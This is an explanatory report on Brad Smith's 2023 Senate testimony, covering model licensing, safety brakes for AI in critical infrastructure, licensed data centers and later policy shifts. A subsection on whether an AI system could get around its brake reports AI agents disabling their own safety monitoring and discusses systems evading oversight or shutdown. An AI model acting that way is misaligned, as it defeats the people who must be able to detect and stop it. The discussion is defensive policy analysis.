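# Brad Smith's Testimony at the September 12, 2023 Senate Hearing on AI Legislation

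## The hearing and what Smith brought to it

On September 12, 2023, Brad Smith, the vice chair and president of Microsoft, asked the United States Congress to require a government license for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, under an independent agency with real oversight. He also asked for a law requiring safety brakes wherever AI controls critical infrastructure, such as the power grid or the water supply. Safety brakes are built-in ways to detect unintended behavior and shut an AI system off.

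Smith made both requests under oath before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, was its ranking member, or senior minority-party senator. This was their third AI hearing of the year. *Blumenthal & Hawley To Hold Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the hearing notice from Blumenthal's office, lists the first two. In May the subcommittee heard Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, as well as Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus of New York University. In July it heard a second group of academics and executives.

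Smith testified alongside William Dally, chief scientist of NVIDIA, which designs the chips on which many AI models run, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), Dally told the senators that AI beyond human control was science fiction and that no country or company held a chokepoint over the technology. Hartzog argued that transparency rules, work to reduce bias and ethical principles were "half measures", necessary but not sufficient, and he called for bans on practices such as emotion recognition and predictive policing. Smith agreed at the hearing that this was no time for half measures, though he proposed no such bans in his written testimony. Senators also questioned the witnesses about election deepfakes, the jobs that AI might eliminate and the use of local news to train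 AI.

The next day Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held a closed forum on AI. More than 60 senators came to hear a panel of 22 people, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, according to The Hill's *Tech CEOs, senators talk risks of AI, need for 'safeguards'* (2023). Hawley stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech", and at the hearing he had thanked Smith for answering questions in public. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023), in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*, reported that everyone in the room raised a hand when Schumer asked whether government should have a role in overseeing AI. But IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed the licenses that other companies favored, so the large technology companies were divided on Smith's main request.

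### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Much of Smith's testimony responded to an outline for an AI law that Blumenthal and Hawley had released the week before. The Office of Senator Blumenthal published the outline, which has five points. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, dates it September 7 and lists it as never enacted. Blumenthal told the witnesses that he hoped for legislation by the end of the year.

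The first, on licensing, would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a license, they would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants and would report on AI's economic effects, including its effects on employment. Its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules to keep the industry from capturing its regulator.

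The senators wanted the oversight body and private citizens to be able to sue AI companies whose systems breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other harms that the law recognizes. They also wanted Congress to make clear that Section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for what their users post, does not apply to AI. They would directly prohibit sexual deepfakes of real people made without consent, AI-generated child sexual abuse material and election interference.

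Under the national security point, export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries, as well as to countries that commit gross human rights violations. Under the transparency point, developers would disclose essential facts about a model's training data, accuracy, limits and safety, and would give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate it. People would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. Providers would watermark deepfakes or label them by other technical means. The oversight body would keep a public database of models and incidents.

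The last point protects consumers and children. People would control how AI systems use their personal data, and strict limits would apply to generative AI involving children. Companies that use AI for consequential decisions would have to install "safety brakes". The senators used this term in an unusual sense, to mean telling a person that AI is making a decision about them and giving that person a right to human review. Smith meant a mechanism that disengages an AI system running, for example, a power grid. But his written testimony credited the framework with recognizing the need for safety brakes, so the two sides appear to agree more on this subject than their texts do.

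In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) called the framework "a strong and positive step". He supported the license, the independent body, testing before release, the transparency requirements and a new generation of export controls. He also liked the senators' separate treatment of developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who use them. The senators wanted Congress to state that Section 230's immunity does not cover AI, while Smith wanted Congress to replace that immunity with "new approaches" that he did not describe. The written testimony takes no position on private lawsuits, which are probably the part of the framework that would expose AI companies to the most unpredictable costs.

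Smith also wanted the senators to address the use of AI to improve government itself. He said the governors of California, North Dakota and Virginia were ahead of Washington in applying AI to health care, education and public services, and suggested that the savings could pay for more and better services. Blumenthal welcomed the idea. It also suited Microsoft's commercial interests, since governments that followed the advice would need to buy AI from a vendor such as Microsoft.

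Smith also wanted any new law to build on two existing nonbinding efforts. The first was a set of voluntary commitments that the White House had announced with leading AI companies on July 21, 2023. The companies promised to have experts attack their most advanced models to find weaknesses (red teaming) and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to invest in cybersecurity and to mark AI-generated audio and images. Microsoft was among the first to sign, and eight more companies, including NVIDIA, joined on the day of the hearing.

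The other was the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Congress ordered this guide in a 2020 law, and NIST completed it in January 2023 to help organizations identify, measure and manage the risks of AI. Smith proposed giving it some force by requiring companies that bid on federal contracts to attest that they followed standards based on it, beginning with AI systems that can affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. He said that voluntary efforts would not be enough, and that the risks of the most capable models were too great to leave to self-regulation.

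### The Blueprint and its three layers

Most of these ideas were a few months old. Smith (2023), in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, had set them out in a paper that Microsoft published on May 25, nine days after Altman called for licensing before the same subcommittee. The Blueprint has five points:

1. Governments and companies should put existing safety frameworks to use, above all NIST's, and build on them.
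2. The law should require effective safety brakes on AI systems that control critical infrastructure.
3. Legal duties should follow the technical structure of AI, with existing law governing applications and new licenses covering the most capable models and the data centers that run them.
4. Companies should be more open about their AI systems, and academic researchers and nonprofit organizations should have better access to AI.
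5. Governments, companies and nonprofit groups should work together to use AI against the social problems that new technology brings.

Smith gave most of his Senate testimony to the second and third points, along with duties to know one's customer, cloud and content, which he adapted from banking. The third point depends on his division of AI into three layers: applications, models, and the data center infrastructure underneath.

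GPT-4, one of the most capable models of 2023, shows how the layers fit together. OpenAI's staff in San Francisco developed it on a supercomputer that Microsoft had built for their exclusive use in a data center just west of Des Moines, Iowa. The machine had more than 285,000 processor cores and more than 10,000 advanced graphics processing units, chips that can do many calculations at once. The data center belongs to the infrastructure layer, and GPT-4 belongs to the model layer. The public uses both through applications such as ChatGPT or Microsoft's Bing Chat. When someone types a question, the application sends it to the model through an application programming interface (API), a standard channel by which one program uses another. The model, running in a data center on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, computes an answer, and the application displays it.

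Smith argued that the law should be split in the same way because the company at each layer controls different things. A data center operator can secure its machines and check who rents them. A model developer can test for dangerous abilities before release. But the effect of AI on particular people often becomes visible only in the application, because the same model may write poems for one customer and sort loan files for another.

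Smith wanted new licenses for models and data centers, but at the applications layer he mostly wanted governments to enforce existing laws. His example was a bank that uses AI to judge mortgage applicants. The law already bars the bank from discriminating by race or gender, and Smith noted in the Blueprint that blaming a machine would be no defense. The bank would have to check that its AI system did not discriminate, and regulators and courts would have to learn enough about AI to judge whether it had. He made the same point at the hearing about the Food and Drug Administration, which he thought should gain AI expertise and keep approving drugs rather than hand that work to a new AI agency.

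Smith's mortgage example shows that existing law still applies when the technology changes, but it is weaker evidence that existing law is enough. Under the senators' framework, the same bank would also have to tell the applicant that AI was making the decision and offer a human review. Smith praised the framework but wrote of the mortgage case, "We don't need new laws to make this happen". Hartzog's objection went further. He told the senators that a system that treats every group equally can still be a more effective tool for manipulating people, so checking it for discrimination does not settle whether anyone should use it.

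Smith did not keep strictly to this division. He told Blumenthal that some of the highest-risk applications, as well as the most advanced models, should need a license before release. He also backed licensing for AI "models and uses" in the summary of his written testimony, though its section on applications does not include a licensing requirement.

### Microsoft's own stake

Microsoft did business at all three layers. It developed AI models, deployed AI in products such as Bing Chat, and ran the cloud on which other companies' models depended. It was also OpenAI's major investor. Microsoft (2023) announced a further multibillion-dollar investment that January, following earlier ones in 2019 and 2021. It said that Azure would be OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and that OpenAI's models would go into Microsoft's consumer and business products. Bloomberg's *Microsoft-OpenAI Partnership Raises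 Antitrust Concerns, FTC Says* (2025) put the total investment at $13 billion.

The rules Smith proposed would apply to Microsoft in several ways. It would need licenses for its data centers and for any "highly capable model" it developed (its term for the few general-purpose models at or near the frontier of ability). OpenAI would need licenses for the models Microsoft resold. If Microsoft supplied AI to run a power grid, it would have to build in safety brakes.

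The same rules could also favor Microsoft. A company of its size can absorb the cost of testing, audits and security requirements more easily than a small competitor. If the most capable models could run only in licensed data centers, developers without their own would have to rent from a licensed operator, and Microsoft would very likely be one. The purchasing rule would require little extra of Microsoft, which had already promised to implement NIST's framework and described its internal standard as closely aligned with that framework.

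Smith anticipated the objection that licensing would favor large companies. He told Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia that a license should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies could have one. In the Blueprint he wrote that a licensed operator need not be a giant cloud company like Microsoft, and that model developers and infrastructure operators could qualify with their own data centers. Those limits are sensible, but he did not propose a way to achieve them, such as lower fees or simpler requirements for small firms. Whether licensing would protect the public or mainly incumbents would depend on details he left to Congress.

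The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later took up the wider concern, publishing a staff report in January 2025 on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. The FTC noted that Microsoft, Amazon and Google each built AI models and also invested in another company that did. Bloomberg reported that the commission was concerned Microsoft could extend its dominance in cloud computing into AI. Microsoft gave up its exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products in July 2026, according to Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*. The relationship has nonetheless become more lucrative. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, found in Microsoft's quarterly filing that OpenAI brought the company $10 billion in revenue, about 11% of its total, in the quarter that ended on September 30, 2026.

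## Licenses for highly capable AI models

In the Blueprint, Smith endorsed Altman's call to license highly capable models and worked out some of the details. A licensing law has to specify which models it covers, which activities require a license, what applicants must show and who decides on applications. Smith was most specific about what applicants must show.

### Which models, and which act

Smith intended the license for very few models. In his written testimony, he said most AI models in use did discrete tasks, such as translating text or recognizing patterns in images, and needed no new legislation. Highly capable models, he said, were trained on internet-scale data and could do a wide range of work without additional training, from drafting a mathematical proof to writing software. At the hearing he suggested there might be one, two or ten models like GPT-4, few enough to make regulation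 relatively easy.

To turn this description into a legal test, Smith proposed in the Blueprint to start with the amount of computation used to train a model. Developers can estimate that figure before training, so they would know whether the law applied to them. But he called it an imperfect proxy for what a model can do and doubted that it would remain useful. Better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less computation, and with a new type of model, computation might no longer indicate ability at all.

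Smith wanted governments to move "in short order" from a computing threshold to one based on measured capabilities. The new threshold would cover models with high ability in areas that matter for safety and security, and breakthroughs that people need to understand before going further. Smith thought this test would last longer but be much harder to write. He did not give a number for the computing threshold or list the capabilities that would replace it.

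Ossoff asked whether the law should cover only the most powerful models at the time or every model above a fixed level of ability. With a fixed level, the number of licensed models would grow each year as the technology spread. If the law covered only the most powerful models, older ones would no longer need a license even though they were as dangerous as before. Smith called this one of the critical questions and said people in industry, government and academia were still working on it.

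Smith's texts also differ on which activity needs a license. In the Blueprint he wrote of a license "to develop or deploy" a highly capable model, which suggests that a regulator could stop a company from training one. A chart in the same paper shows a narrower license that covers deployment, and puts training under the data center's license. When Ossoff asked him to choose, Smith said the license should mostly be for deployment, by which he meant releasing the model itself more than each product built on it. He added that companies might have to tell an independent authority when a training run begins and ends.

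If only deployment required a license, a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally, or have it stolen, before any official had reviewed it. Requiring a license for development would close that gap, but officials would have to evaluate a model that did not yet exist. Notice of training runs is a compromise in which the regulator would at least know what was coming, though Smith did not say that it could halt a run.

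### What the applicant must show, and to whom

Under the Blueprint's conditions, a developer would notify the regulator before a large training run. The developer would assess the model's risks, looking especially for dangerous or breakthrough capabilities, and its own staff and outside experts would test the model extensively before release. There would be several checkpoints along the way. The limits on deployment would depend on the remaining risks and how well users, regulators and others could manage them. Monitoring would continue after release to make sure that the safeguards worked and people stayed in control. The model would also have to run in a licensed data center.

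Smith repeated nearly all of these conditions in his written testimony in September, but in softer terms. He wrote that a license "may require" advance notice and risk assessments. He had called monitoring after release essential in May, but now wrote that it "may also help". Perhaps he was only leaving room for Congress to decide.

The larger gap in both texts is that Smith never said which test results should lead the regulator to refuse a license. A company could complete every test, learn that its model gave real help to someone building a biological weapon, and still not know whether the law allowed it to release the model. Congress or the regulator would have to set that limit, and it would probably be the most contested part of the law.

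Smith wanted the new, independent agency to base its licensing decisions on common industry standards, partly so that the government would not "slow everything down". He also wanted like-minded countries to cooperate, so that a system one country had evaluated as safe could qualify as safe in another.

Google, by contrast, opposed a "Department of AI" in comments to the Commerce Department in June 2023. It favored a hub-and-spoke system, in which a central body such as NIST would advise the existing regulators of each industry. Smith had quoted Google with approval in the Blueprint on the need for those regulators to update their rules, but he was discussing applications. His position on models is more convincing than Google's because a general-purpose model belongs to no single industry, so it is unclear which regulator would check it for dangerous abilities before release under Google's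 plan.

### The case for a gate before release

Smith argued that the abilities of these models are hard to predict. Developers had found some unexpected abilities in larger models that they could not have observed in smaller ones. Even after rigorous testing, Smith wrote, Microsoft had sometimes learned a model's limits only through controlled releases to users. He also argued that self-restraint was not enough. He credited American developers with high safety standards, but expected some people to use AI as a weapon and others to underestimate the dangers. He concluded that the government should check a model before the public gets it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he told Blumenthal that this was "real accountability", because a company could not proceed until it had passed the check.

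The point about self-restraint is hard to dispute, since voluntary standards bind only the companies that adopt them. The point about prediction supports some kind of oversight, but it also weakens the case for relying on approval before release, because no test at that stage will find every ability if some appear only in use. Smith's answer was to control deployment and keep monitoring. For that to work, the regulator would need to be able to restrict or withdraw a model it had already licensed, and he did not spell out such a power.

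*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek et al., 2023), a paper written partly by staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made a fuller case for regulation that July. It argued that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and that capable models are hard to keep from spreading. Its proposed safety standards closely resemble Smith's conditions: risk assessment before deployment, outside scrutiny, deployment decisions based on the results, and monitoring afterward. It treated licensing as one way to enforce these standards, and giving a supervisory authority the power to enforce them directly as another.

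### Drivers and aircraft

Smith compared the license to a driver's license, telling Blumenthal, "You can't drive a car until you get a license." A driver's license goes to a person, who may then drive almost any ordinary car. The comparison is therefore closer to the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, which would license companies that had adequate programs for testing and managing risk, than to a system that approves each model.

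His comparison with aircraft fits his proposal better. He told Ossoff that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that a new Boeing plane is safe before Boeing can sell it to United Airlines. The government would likewise certify a future model, which he called "GPT-12", before its release. The regulator would also follow the model's development, as it might follow the building of a new airliner. The comparison also holds because most businesses that buy access to an AI model cannot test it thoroughly, just as passengers and airlines cannot inspect a plane's design for themselves.

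In his written testimony, Smith also used aviation to explain international cooperation. Common standards set through the International Civil Aviation Organization allow an airplane to fly from Brussels to New York without being refitted on the way.

The comparison with airliners fails on the points that matter most for testing. An airliner has one main job, and engineers have decades of experience with the ways it can fail. Smith said that the outer limits of a highly capable model may become clear only when people use it. A model has no fixed use, so a regulator would have to consider what thousands of customers might do with it, including those who mean harm. Someone could also copy a model onto a drive and modify it at home.

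Even in aviation, certification has failed badly. Blumenthal cited the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of successful American leadership, because airlines around the world looked to the United States to approve the redesigned plane. But the FAA had also certified the original design, after delegating part of the work to Boeing, and two crashes of that version killed 346 people. An AI license would likewise be only as reliable as the regulator's ability to check the company's claims, and an AI regulator would start with far less experience than the FAA had.

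### Objections to licensing

The common objection that licenses would shut out small firms and open models seems exaggerated for most small firms. A company would have to spend heavily on training before it reached the computing threshold, and a startup that built an application on another company's licensed model would generally not need its own model license. The burden would fall on new companies that tried to compete at the frontier.

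Smith's conditions are harder to apply to open models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run it. After release, these developers cannot choose the data centers where the model runs or monitor how people use it. Smith wrote that Congress needed to consider the effect on open-source models. He also told Ossoff that Microsoft was building safety systems into its data centers so that open models could run there without causing harm. But users could avoid those systems by running the model elsewhere. Taken literally, Smith's conditions would rule out the open release of any highly capable model, and he did not say whether he accepted that result.

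Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, rejected licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that the falling cost of training would make it impractical to keep capable models from people who would misuse them, and that licensing would concentrate AI in a few companies. They preferred to strengthen defenses against the harms themselves. This is a serious argument against any plan that depends on keeping models scarce. It is weaker against a license that only requires the largest developers to test a model before they sell it, because those tests would have some value even if other models went unlicensed.

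Smith asked Ossoff to imagine an academic who builds an open model that does four things well, compared with GPT-4's 10,000. The model needs less data and fewer chips, but someone could use it to create the next virus that spreads around the planet. Smith said such a model would need safety controls too, and called the problem a "conundrum".

Smith's licensing plan does not solve the problem of a small model that could help someone make a virus. The model would fall below a computing threshold meant for GPT-4, and a threshold low enough to include it would also include many harmless research projects. A capability threshold would cover it in principle, but only if somebody tested it, and a developer who expected to be exempt might never do so. Dally wanted to regulate AI by how it is used, with stricter rules for AI that decides on a medical procedure than for AI that controls the temperature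 in a building. That would not catch the model either, since a person making a virus would not ask for permission. A license for large models would therefore leave a serious risk uncovered, though that is no reason to leave large models unchecked.

Dally's main objection was that models are easy to move. He said the parameters of even very large models would fit on a large USB drive, and developers who could not train a model in the United States would train it elsewhere. NVIDIA, which sold the chips, had a commercial reason to oppose limits on training. But Smith had already conceded in the Blueprint that moving a model's weights across borders was "currently trivial".

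In his opening statement, Dally accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors could face stricter licensing. He also told Ossoff that the government could effectively regulate the use and deployment of models, though not their creation. His objection therefore applies mainly to a license to develop models. It is weaker against a license to deploy them, which Smith mostly favored, because a company has to offer its model in the United States to reach American customers.

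Before Dally spoke, Ossoff had asked how anyone could police a dangerous model that was so easy to move once trained. Smith answered that governments would have to coordinate, probably beginning with like-minded countries. He pointed to banks, which have had to know their customers for about 30 years. Criminals still move money, but he thought the rules had done a lot of good. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a bank takes part in every transfer it handles, while a copied model can run without any further contact with its developer.

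Smith later told another Senate committee that Microsoft had analyzed an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and changed it to remove harmful side effects (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). He noted that other people were also allowed to change it. They could presumably remove safeguards as easily as add them. An American licensing requirement could have kept companies from selling the model in the United States, but it could not have recalled copies already distributed.

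Hartzog considered audits, assessments and certifications necessary, but warned that companies turn them into box-checking exercises that leave harmful business models in place. He wanted lawmakers to ask whether some AI systems should exist at all, and said that if a company could not make a system safe, "it shouldn't exist." Smith agreed that licensing would not be enough to address every issue. A license goes further than an audit if the regulator can refuse it, but Smith set no grounds for refusal. Hartzog's warning therefore applies to the proposal as it stood, because a regulator that could only confirm that a company had done its tests would also be checking boxes.

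### What became of the proposal

Congress did not enact the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. The Biden administration put a small part of the idea into effect in October 2023 with an executive order that required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The industry's position had changed by May 2025. In *Winning the AI Race*, his written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee for May 8, Smith (2025) asked for faster permits for data centers, more electricians, training in AI skills and fewer limits on exports to friendly countries. He did not mention licenses for AI models. The closest he came was to support security standards for data centers that receive advanced American chips.

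Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's Republican chairman, asked how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI would be. Altman, who had asked for licensing two years earlier, said it would be disastrous. Smith agreed and warned that "pre-approval requirements", including those of the states, would slow innovation. Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, then said he did not think anyone on his side of the committee was proposing European-style preapproval.

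Smith was open to some checks before release. Near the end of the hearing, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year pause on comprehensive state regulation of AI, or some other way for federal law to override the states. Smith answered that it would help the industry if the federal government could lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews". He also described the companies' own process, in which a joint Microsoft and OpenAI board decided whether a model was safe to deploy.

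His two answers can be reconciled, because a review need not include the power to block a release. They are much harder to reconcile with his 2023 testimony, because a license that a company must obtain before release is a pre-approval requirement. No senator asked him about the change. He seems to have stopped asking for the license and to have opposed at least its stricter forms by then, while still accepting some federal role before release.

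Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject in September 2025, when they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would set up a testing program for advanced AI at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part before deploying a covered system, or face penalties of at least $1 million a day. They would have to cooperate with the tests, but the bill would not in itself require them to pass. It defined covered systems by training computation, using the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the executive order. Smith had called such a threshold a temporary measure more than two years earlier.

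In 2026 the government began restricting models without a licensing law. Stan (2026) reported in *Brad Smith* that in June the Commerce Department invoked export controls to take two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market worldwide over a cybersecurity concern. A few weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to delay the public release of its GPT-5.6 models, and only government-vetted partners got early access. Both restrictions had eased by July 9, when Fortune published an interview with Smith. "What we really have right now is regulation without transparent or complete rules," he said, and he complained that businesses could not plan. He thought Washington had been right to act on the concern about Fable 5 but had used the wrong tool.

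The episode strengthens one part of his 2023 argument. Officials who see a serious risk may intervene whether or not Congress has passed a law, and under a license with published conditions, developers would at least know beforehand what they had to show. But lighter rules could also give companies that certainty if the government published and followed them.

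## Safety brakes and licensed data centers

Smith meant the model license to catch dangers before a company released a model. His other main request was for safety brakes on AI that already controls critical infrastructure. In his written testimony, he left the design of the brakes open because it would depend on the system, but every brake would have to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and disengage or deactivate the AI system if it behaved in unintended ways.

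### The four steps

Smith divided the scheme into four steps:

1. Regulators define which AI systems that control critical infrastructure are risky enough to need a safety brake.
2. Developers build the brake into the design of those systems.
3. Deployers test and monitor the systems, and prove that they can operate the brake and keep the system under human control.
4. The systems run only in licensed data centers, whose operators can intervene if the brake in the application fails.

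Splitting responsibility between developers and deployers is sensible because a developer knows how its system works, while a deployer such as a utility knows its grid and employs the people who will be on duty when something goes wrong. Smith pointed to school buses, where the rules cover both the emergency brake and the driver's training in how to use it.

The deployer's duty to prove human control could be the hardest to satisfy. In the Blueprint, Smith wanted deployers to test each component and to review an AI model in the context of the product or service that would use it. He also wrote that it "should be provable" that people can remain in control at all times. A utility can show in a drill that its staff can switch an AI system off, but it cannot easily show that the system will do no damage before they notice a problem. If regulators demanded that much proof, they would probably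 keep highly capable models out of critical infrastructure. Smith did not propose this, though it may be the right result for some systems.

Smith wrote that relatively few AI systems in 2023 had enough control over critical infrastructure to need a brake. He still wanted Congress to start on the rules, because he expected such systems to become common.

### Which systems would need a brake

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a federal body, lists 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, communications and emergency services. Companies in those sectors use AI for many ordinary tasks, so Smith proposed a narrower test. Regulators could begin with highly capable systems that meet all four of these conditions:

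- They take decisions or actions that affect large networks.
- They process or direct physical inputs and outputs.
- They operate at least semi-autonomously.
- They could cause large-scale harm if they failed. In the Blueprint, Smith counted economic and environmental harm as well as physical harm.

Three invented cases show how the test might work. In the first, an AI system balances a regional power grid by adjusting the output of power plants every few seconds, without waiting for approval. In the second, a utility's chatbot answers customers' questions about their bills. In the third, an AI system reads road sensors and recommends changes to traffic signals, which a human operator accepts or rejects.

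| Condition | Grid balancer | Utility chatbot | Traffic adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affects a large network | Yes | No | Only through the operator |
| Physical inputs or outputs | Yes | No | Yes, from road sensors |
| At least semi-autonomous | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Risk of large-scale harm | Yes | No | Possibly |
| **Needs a brake** | **Yes** | **No** | **Probably not** |

The chatbot is an easy case, and Smith named customer service agents in the Blueprint as an example of low-risk AI. But it might no longer be low-risk if the utility let it connect and disconnect customers' power. It would then have physical effects, and an error repeated across a million accounts could do serious harm. Regulators would therefore have to review what a company lets its AI system do, and do so again whenever the company gives the system new powers.

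The traffic adviser is harder to classify. An operator formally makes every decision, but one who receives a recommendation every few seconds may begin to accept them all, and then the AI system is effectively running the traffic signals. A regulator would need to know how often operators reject the advice.

Smith's limit to "highly capable" systems also leaves a gap. A program that only balances a power grid might be too specialized to qualify as highly capable in his sense, but its failure could black out a region. Smith did say that regulators could start with highly capable systems "at least initially". The test would be better without the limit, because the four conditions already describe the danger.

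### Elevators, circuit breakers and the power grid

Smith's favorite comparison for AI safety brakes was with the elevator. In the Blueprint, he described how Elisha Otis demonstrated a new safety brake at the World's Fair in New York in 1854. Otis cut the cable holding his elevator above the crowd, and the brake caught the car. City building codes later required such brakes. At the hearing, Smith compared an AI safety brake to a circuit breaker, which stops the flow of electricity in a building when necessary.

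These examples support his general argument that governments can accept a dangerous technology and still require a backup for when it fails. They are less helpful for designing that backup. Stopping an elevator or cutting off a circuit solves the immediate problem. An elevator car stopped between floors is safe until someone frees the passengers, and a tripped circuit breaker leaves a room dark but prevents a fire.

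Supply and demand on a power grid have to stay closely matched from moment to moment. If a safety brake switches off the AI system that matches them and nothing takes its place, customers may lose power. The brake would therefore need an older automatic controller, or trained staff, ready to take over immediately. Staff who have left the job to AI for years may be out of practice.

Smith's wording allows for such a handover, since "disengage" can mean returning control to people, and he mentioned resilience in the Blueprint. But none of his four steps expressly requires a deployer to have another way of running the infrastructure. This is the most important omission in the scheme. His aviation example is a better model than the elevator, because a collision avoidance system helps the pilots, who make the decision and keep flying, rather than stopping the airplane in midair.

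A brake also needs a trigger. Otis's brake engaged when the cable lost tension, and a circuit breaker trips when the current is too high, but unintended behavior by an AI system has no single sign like these. Engineers could set limits on the grid's voltage and frequency, and disengage the AI system whenever the grid crossed them. This would work even if nobody understood why the AI system had gone wrong, but it would miss mistakes that stayed within the limits, such as slowly using up the reserve power the grid would need in an emergency.

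#### Could an AI system get around the brake?

In the Blueprint, Smith asked whether an AI system could override its safety brakes, or predict how people would respond and work around them. His answer relied on tests by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that had checked GPT-4 and Anthropic's model Claude for dangerous abilities such as evading human oversight and becoming hard to shut down. The center concluded that neither model was capable enough to do those things.

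This was a reasonable answer in 2023, but only a temporary one. The tests covered the abilities of two models and did not examine whether a particular brake would work on a stronger model. Smith recognized part of the problem when he supported the center's call for more research and said the need to prepare for future models was a reason to regulate the most capable ones.

In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI had described agents weakening its safety monitoring. This matters for Smith's scheme because a brake depends on monitoring to detect trouble. An AI system that weakened the monitoring could defeat the brake without touching the off switch, even if it was not trying to avoid a shutdown. The best protection is probably to put the monitoring and the brake on separate equipment that the AI system has no permission to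 change. Smith's extra brake in the data center is a step in that direction, though he did not say that the AI system must have no access to it.

#### Dally's alternative

Dally proposed a simpler form of control. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he told Blumenthal that AI is a computer program that takes an input and produces an output, and that it cannot cause harm unless someone connects the output to something that can. Wherever grievous harm was possible, he wanted a human being between the output and the harm, which he thought would keep AI from shutting down the power grid or making airplanes fall out of the sky.

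Under Dally's approach, a person approves an action before it takes effect, while under Smith's, a person or an automatic system can stop the AI after it has begun to act. Prior approval is safer for slow decisions with large consequences, such as taking a power plant out of service. It would work poorly for the hypothetical grid balancer, because an operator could not study each adjustment in time, and approving them all at a glance would add little protection.

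Dally said in the same answer that people use AI in autonomous vehicles all the time, but his rule does not fit that use, because no one approves each turn of the wheel when a vehicle drives itself. Regulators could combine the two ideas by requiring human approval when there is time for it and a safety brake otherwise.

### Licensed data centers and KY3C

Smith wanted the data center license to support both the safety brake and the rest of his plan. To get a license, an operator would have to meet technical requirements for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and possibly comply with export controls. He compared this with how governments regulate telecommunications networks.

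A licensed data center operator would have a continuing duty to protect highly capable models from attack and to exchange information about threats with the model's developer and the regulator. It could also help the regulator check that developers had their model licenses. The Blueprint raised the possibility of operators reporting any use of computing power large enough to suggest a major training run, so that the regulator could investigate.

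Data centers are a practical place to enforce rules because a building full of specialized chips is much harder to hide than a copy of a model, and an inspector can visit it. But American licenses would not cover data centers abroad, as Dally implied when he warned about developers moving elsewhere.

The license also fits some infrastructure better than others. In his opening statement, Smith included "all of the self-driving cars on our roads" among the systems that might need a brake. Sending each braking decision to a distant data center would take too long, so much of a car's AI has to run in the car. Smith may have allowed for such differences when he told Senator Ossoff that safety systems should exist at "one, two, or all three levels" of the technology (applications, models and data centers). His written proposal was stricter because it always required the data center to provide another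 point of intervention.

Smith did not say who would decide to use the data center's brake. A cloud company can see how its computers are running, but it may know little about the condition of a customer's power grid. It might cause a blackout if it could stop the utility's AI system without permission, but having to wait for permission would make its brake less useful when the utility's staff had made a mistake. A utility could avoid this conflict by qualifying for a license and running its own data center, as Smith proposed to allow, but one company would then control both brakes. Smith expected "close and regular coordination" among the deployer, the data center operator and the regulator. Before an emergency, they would need to agree on who would make the final decision.

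The KY3C duties extend the banking rule of knowing one's customer to cloud services and content. In high-risk or sensitive cases, cloud operators would have to know the customers using a highly capable model, and model developers or operators of sensitive applications might share that duty. Developers would have to know their cloud, which meant using a licensed data center. Deployers would mark images, audio and video that AI had made or altered, at least where the risk of harm was significant, so that the public could recognize them. Smith conceded that Congress would have to balance crime prevention and national security against privacy and freedom of expression, but he thought it could do so by concentrating on the riskiest uses.

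Smith told Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, that if someone abused an AI system, these checks would help the company identify and stop that person. Hartzog warned Ossoff that trying to follow the entire chain of AI could require unprecedented surveillance and would fail anyway. Ossoff shared his concern about privacy.

Hartzog's objection is convincing against any plan to track every model and user. It is weaker against checking the identity of a company that rents thousands of chips, since a cloud operator already has to bill that customer. The checks would intrude far more on privacy if operators also had to examine what ordinary people asked a model. Smith left open who should collect and keep the customer data, so it is hard to judge how intrusive his proposal would have been.

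### The emergency brake in 2026

Smith again proposed a safety brake in October 2026, when he called for global rules. According to *Milk is more regulated than AI, Microsoft’s Brad Smith tells the BBC* (Constantin, 2026), he wanted a "safety brake or emergency brake" on any AI system that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure. Both the companies running the models and the underlying cloud infrastructure would have one.

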